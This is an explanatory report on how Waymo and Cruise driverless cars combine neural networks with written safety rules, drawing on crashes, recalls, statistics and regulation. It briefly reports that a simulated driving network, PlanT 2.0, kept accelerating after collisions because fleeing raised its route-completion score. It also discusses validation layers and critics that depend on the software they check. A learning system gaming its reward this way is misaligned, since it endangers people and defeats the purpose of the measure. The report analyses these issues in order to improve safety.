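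Cruise's system already used a neural network to predict movement. While the woman was still walking through the taxi's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the network predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived. The prediction was right, but Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for what would happen to her if they collided. It checked only whether either would enter the taxi's path. A network trained to predict how road users affect one another might have made the taxi brake earlier, if its training included enough examples of collisions.

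After the impact, a network trained on ordinary driving would probably have done no better than Cruise's rules. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a driving network trained only on successful drives, so it had no examples of how to behave after a crash. In simulation, it often kept accelerating after a collision and hit something again. Sometimes this improved its score, because the car left the scene and completed more of its route.

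Engineers could add simulated collisions to the training data and reward the network for staying still. But they would first have to decide when a car should stay still and for how long, as Cruise's engineers did for their written rule. They would also need to check that the network had learned to stop for a person it could not see, not just for the dummies and camera views in its training. It would be much easier to check a separate written rule that held the brakes on after any collision with a possible pedestrian until a remote operator released them.

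## Waymo's learned driving in emergencies and unusual situations

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the leading operator of driverless taxis in the United States. Neural networks generate possible paths for its cars, and a separate layer of software can reject those paths. The cars crash much less often than human drivers, but they have passed stopped school buses, driven fast through construction zones and stalled across San Francisco during a power cut.

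### How the car chooses a path

Early versions of Waymo's software used many specialised networks, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for recognising when a light turned green. Engineers have since replaced them with a few large ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the car now plans its path:

1. A fast network combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects and their properties, along with embeddings, which are long strings of numbers that carry further information in a form people can't read.
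2. A slower vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from the camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, the lane may be clear, but this model can prompt the car to turn round.
3. A third network uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories, or planned paths, for the car.
4. A validation layer checks the proposed trajectories.

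The second step can contribute little in the last second before a crash. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and don't have enough spatial awareness. When a child runs into the road, the response has to come from the faster networks.

Engineers train those networks partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They first train "teacher" models that are too large to run in a car, then train smaller "student" models to imitate them. Researchers similarly trained small networks to imitate the ACAS Xu table. But a teacher model is itself a learned policy, so Waymo has no table of right answers to check the student against.

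Waymo once relied heavily on recordings of human drivers. Its driverless cars have now covered far more miles than those recordings, and the software learns largely from the fleet's own experience. A separate set of networks, called the Critic, searches the fleet's recordings for poor driving. Engineers generate better alternatives, add them to the training data and test the updated software in simulation before releasing it.

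Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the driving software would be "grading its own homework". But the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so they could make the same mistakes. If that model were poor at recognising a school bus's stop arm, a car might pass the bus and the Critic might not flag it.

### What remains explicit

Because the first step produces named objects as well as embeddings, other software can test whether a proposed path would hit one. The validation layer, which Waymo calls a "hard backstop", checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws. Engineers also choose the rewards used in training, the faults the Critic is meant to detect and the standard a new version must meet before release. Waymo's two accounts give no values for any of these, so an outsider cannot work out how close its software may bring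 a car to a pedestrian. UN Regulation 157, by contrast, lets an outsider work out when a car must avoid a cut-in.

The layer resembles the monitor in run-time assurance, but it isn't a simple program. Waymo describes it as "AI-based" and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. Even when a limit is explicit, a network may judge whether a path will break it, and engineers then have to verify that network too. Waymo says the network that generates the trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation", so the layer may depend partly on the software it checks. If both miss the same pedestrian, even a well-written rule about keeping clear of pedestrians won't help.

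### One network from sensors to steering

In a pure end-to-end system, a single network takes in raw sensor data and outputs steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that go further in this direction. The main argument for the end-to-end approach is that nobody has to decide in advance which information matters. If one program detects a cyclist and passes only the cyclist's position and speed to a planning program, the planning program can't use the cyclist's glance over one shoulder, but a single network could.

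Waymo accepts much of this argument. It gave up its specialised networks partly to avoid "brittle human priors", and it lets corrections pass through the whole system during training. The main disagreement is over whether to keep a description of the scene that separate software can inspect.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems "are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. He gave no test results, and Axios points out that the industry standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo because of its head start. A rival could also recover some of the protection by running a separate detection system alongside an end-to-end network to check the network's plans, but it would have to maintain a second system.

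### A modelled driver who never looks away

Waymo judges how well its cars respond in an emergency by comparing them with a reference driver model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". The modelled driver is never drunk or tired and always looks at the danger, which no real person does all the time.

The driver models in UN Regulation 157 use a fixed delay of 0.75 seconds before braking. In NIEON, the delay depends on surprise:

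1. The driver expects something, for example that the car ahead will keep its speed.
2. Evidence appears that contradicts this. As The Robot Report explains, the onset of surprise starts the clock.
3. The response time depends on how the situation develops. Waymo (2022) gives the example of a car ahead that suddenly brakes hard, to which the driver reacts quickly. If the danger develops slowly, the driver takes longer.
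4. A second model then determines the evasive manoeuvre.

Measuring surprise requires a model of what the driver expected. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, the researchers define surprise as a violated expectation and propose using machine-learning models to generate those expectations. Klein and colleagues similarly explained the fire officer's escape from the burning house as a response to violated expectations. NIEON turns part of that explanation into a calculation. It still needs decision parameters, but they describe how a response follows from surprise instead of setting the same delay for every case.

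Waymo tested the model on reconstructions of fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) describes simulations in which either NIEON or Waymo's software took the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's sudden action. The researchers left out vehicles struck from behind, since their drivers could hardly have avoided the crash. The Robot Report gives the results:

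| Simulated driver | Crashes prevented | Reduction in serious injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON | 62% | 84% |
| Waymo's software | 75% | 93% |

Waymo's software had about a third fewer crashes than the NIEON benchmark (25 for every 38), and its remaining risk of serious injury was less than half as high. But one city has few such fatal crashes in a decade, so a handful of cases could account for the difference. Waymo also built both the software and the benchmark.

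The comparison covers only what happens after the danger appears. NIEON starts with the speed and position that Waymo's car had at that point. This isolates how well each one reacts, which is what the researchers wanted to measure. It can't show whether a careful person would already have been driving more slowly.

### The collision in Santa Monica

That limitation mattered on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. At about 8:30 am the car had dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left into a street where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly in front of it, from behind a large SUV. The empty Waymo car braked and hit her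 with its front right corner.

She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped almost at once and, unlike the Cruise taxi in San Francisco, stayed there until a remote assistance agent directed it to the side of the road.

In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo reported that its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. According to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph.

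The gap between 6 mph and 14 mph comes from a small difference in when braking began. A car braking steadily at 8 m/s² needs about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph, and 1.2 metres to slow from 17 mph to 14 mph. If both cars braked at that rate, the modelled human began braking about 2 metres, or about a quarter of a second, later than the Waymo.

The table shows how the starting speed would change the result, assuming that the Waymo car began braking 0.3 seconds after the girl came into view and that she would have been in the same place whatever the car's speed.

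| Speed when she appears | Braking as early as the Waymo car | Braking a quarter of a second later |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | Hits her at about 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The 15 mph row is realistic because the collision happened only about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15 mph school zone. If the car had kept to 15 mph for another two seconds, it would probably have stopped short of her. A human with slower reactions would have needed to drive at about 12 mph to do the same. These figures are rough because the reported speeds are approximate, but a few miles per hour mattered at least as much as the quarter of a second.

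This supports the main objection to Waymo's comparison. Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that models like NIEON test what a car does once it sees a child, not whether it should already have been driving more cautiously. There were reasons for caution in this case, since NHTSA (2026) lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the car exercised appropriate caution. Koopman also told Axios in *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, called on Waymo to release its video.

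In Waymo's defence, the car was travelling well below the 25 mph speed limit where it hit her. But it had just turned a corner and may still have been speeding up.

In June Waymo introduced a successor to NIEON that could address part of the objection. According to Waymo (2026), the new model, ReD (for "reference driver"), updates its estimates as a scene develops and selects braking, swerving or both. It can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. Waymo and its partners at TU Delft published the research in *Nature Communications* and released the code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can test it. If they started the model well before the girl appeared, they could estimate how fast a careful driver would have passed that queue. They would still have to decide what probability such a driver should assign to a child being behind a parked car, which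 is the same number Schratter and colleagues used to adjust how cautiously their car drove.

### What the crash statistics show

The best independent evidence on ordinary driving comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research nonprofit that US car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years.

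The researchers first had to make the two sets of records comparable. Companies must report even minor crashes of automated cars to the federal government, whereas state databases contain only the crashes of human-driven cars that police recorded. The researchers read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They classed 22 per cent of all crashes of highly automated vehicles as "reportable" or "maybe reportable", and two thirds of those happened with no driver.

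Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40 per cent less often. The second figure is evidence against frequent nuisance activations, because cars that often braked hard for no reason would probably be hit from behind more often.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement of each description and on mileage that Waymo partly supplied. It also compares driverless crashes that should have been reported with human crashes that were. Since people don't report every crash they should, the comparison probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. Teoh and colleagues limit their findings to the driverless vehicles they studied, and warn that reading every description by hand won't be practical as fleets grow.

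Waymo's own figures are more favourable. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports reductions of 82 to 92 per cent in three measures of more serious crashes over more than 170 million miles up to December 2025. By the end of June 2026 the total had passed 270 million miles, and Waymo (2026) estimates that at least 841 people avoided injuries as a result. This distance is still too short to compare deaths reliably. US traffic kills roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over that distance.

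Crash rates also give little information about unusual situations because they leave out incidents without a collision, such as a car passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance.

### Stalled cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo cars blocked streets and the company suspended its service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

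Waymo said afterwards that it had designed the cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a request to a remote assistance agent to confirm that it could go. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that the agents fell behind, and the cars waited in the road.

Suppose, for example, that the agents can answer 40 requests a minute and 60 arrive. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask has to wait five minutes. These requests are a sensible precaution when one traffic light fails, but they can block traffic across a city when all the lights fail together. A test of one car at one junction wouldn't reveal the problem.

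The cause was therefore mainly a procedure that people had written, combined with too few people to carry it out. Waymo responded by revising the procedure and giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed with less help. It also suspended the service temporarily.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. This would be one of the easiest traffic laws to write as a decision rule. Yet Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin, and both NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating the Austin incidents, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026).

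Waymo changed the software and filed a recall in December 2025, but the change doesn't seem to have been enough. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 the agency began examining whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said all its cars had the new software. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

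The count shows that the fault remained after the change, but not that the cars got worse, because the fleet has driven many more miles since the change than in the few months before it. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, and the company has said it is confident that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Koopman replies that the available data suggest the cars are perhaps ten times worse, although he doesn't set out the calculation.

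These failures are puzzling because Waymo's validation layer checks traffic laws. One explanation is that checking this explicit law depends on the car's learned recognition of a school bus's lights and stop arm. If the car fails to recognise that the arm is out, the rule has no effect. A wrong answer from a remote assistance agent could also prevent the rule from being applied. It isn't clear how many incidents each of these explains, so it's also unclear whether Waymo needs more training data, a stricter rule or better instructions for its agents.

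In the meantime, the safest choice might be a stricter rule that requires a Waymo car to stop for any stationary school bus unless the car detects with high confidence that the bus's lights are off. The car would then stop unnecessarily behind some parked buses, and designers would have to decide how many such stops to accept.

### Construction zones

Waymo's cars also drove through construction zones on freeways at speed. By July 2026 the company had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

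Claims Journal gives no technical cause. The cars may have failed to recognise the cones and signs, or recognised them and still planned a path through. Waymo's detailed maps could also have contributed, because they are out of date in a construction zone. Waymo treats the map as one input among several and uses the onboard computer mainly for what is new or moving, such as a temporary stop sign. Training then determines how much the software relies on the map when the sensors disagree with it, and this may not be written down as a number.

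Suspending freeway service restricts where the cars drive, which works whatever the cause of the problem. The ASTM standard for aircraft allows the same remedy where no monitor covers a situation. But Waymo can only restrict driving in situations it can identify in advance, and keeping its cars off freeways is easier than keeping them away from every school bus.

### Police, fire trucks and ambulances

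In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers about driverless cars that got in the way of emergency crews. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the warning that a vehicle which "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public." Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, told Claims Journal that emergency crews don't bring extra people to drive such a car away.

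The letter concerned an industry-wide pattern that probably has several causes. Waymo uses its vision-language model to interpret an officer's hand signals, which can contradict a traffic light. More training could improve this learned behaviour. A car that stops in front of a fire station to wait for help has a different problem, because its default response is wrong for that place.

NHTSA asked the companies for fixes and planned to meet them, but the letter prescribed no particular one. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California would go further. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes its main requirements:

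- Companies must run an emergency hotline around the clock and answer within 30 seconds.
- Emergency services can order driverless cars to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and the cars must comply within two minutes.
- NHTSA must set minimum standards for how the cars support emergency crews within two years.

Ordering cars out of an area would work whether they follow a learned policy or a written rule, because it doesn't depend on how well they interpret a scene. It would help less in the first two minutes, when an ambulance may already be waiting behind a car.

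### The plan to test "behavioral competencies"

The United States has no federal standard for how well an automated car must drive. When NHTSA asked for comments on such standards in 2020, it considered them premature, SEMA News reported. It now plans to define "behavioral competencies", or things an automated car must be able to do, and to write a test for each. Morrison told Claims Journal that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. The UN's new regulation takes nearly the opposite approach and relies on safety cases.

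The federal regulatory agenda, published by the Office of Management and Budget, lists the plan as a pre-rule, with a first notice scheduled for October 2026. NHTSA will use that notice only to request comments. It must then publish a proposal and consider comments on it before issuing a binding standard. In September the US Department of Transportation promised the first competency standards in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, but Fischer (2026) explains in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the strategy creates no new obligations.

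Morrison wants to finish the standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, published in July 2026, announced a $5 million expert group to gather data for the standards. The group is funded for three years, so it could still be working several months after that deadline. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance for the first time since 2017, including on emergency crews, remote assistance and what a car should do after a crash.

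### What a test can show about a learned policy

One advantage of testing a learned policy by its behaviour is that the tester doesn't need to understand the network. A car that drives past a bus with its stop arm out has failed, whatever the reason, and a single failure is strong evidence of a fault.

Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. A car that illegally drives past one in every 1,000 stopped school buses has a 94 per cent chance of completing 60 test runs without a mistake. If Waymo's whole fleet had that failure rate and met 1,000 such buses a day, it would break the law about once a day. To be reasonably sure that the failure rate was below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

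Those runs would also have to vary. If every test used the same bus on the same straight road, the network could learn that scene and still fail when a tree hid the stop arm. An engineer can read a written rule to see which condition triggers the stop. A network might stop because of the flashing lights or because the other cars in the test have stopped, and a tester watching it couldn't tell which. Testers can find out by removing the other cars, but they first have to suspect that those cars matter.

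This conflicts with US law, which, according to the Office of Management and Budget, requires a standard's tests to be objective, practicable and repeatable. If a test is repeatable, the developer knows exactly what to train for. NHTSA could reduce the problem by publishing a range of conditions, such as the bus's position and the time of day, and drawing the actual runs at random from it. Two cars would then face slightly different tests but have to meet the same pass mark.

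The starting point of a test also affects what it measures. If testers in a case like Santa Monica set the car's speed at 17 mph and then release a dummy child, they measure the car's reactions, much as NIEON does. They can also measure its caution by letting it choose its own speed past a queue outside a school.

*Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes that manufacturers demonstrate how a car behaves when ordinary rules conflict with emergency directions and as its confidence drops. It also proposes defining what remote operators may authorise and logging what they do. Some failures, though, need a larger test than one car on a track. To reproduce the San Francisco power cut, testers would have to simulate hundreds of cars requesting help at once and measure how long they waited.

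Engineers who change one written rule can often work out which cases it affects. But when Waymo retrains a network to handle school buses better, the car's responses to cyclists and fire engines may also change, because they depend on the same weights. Test results from the old version may therefore no longer hold. A regulator could require Waymo to repeat every test after every update, or accept simulation for most tests if track tests showed that the simulator was accurate.
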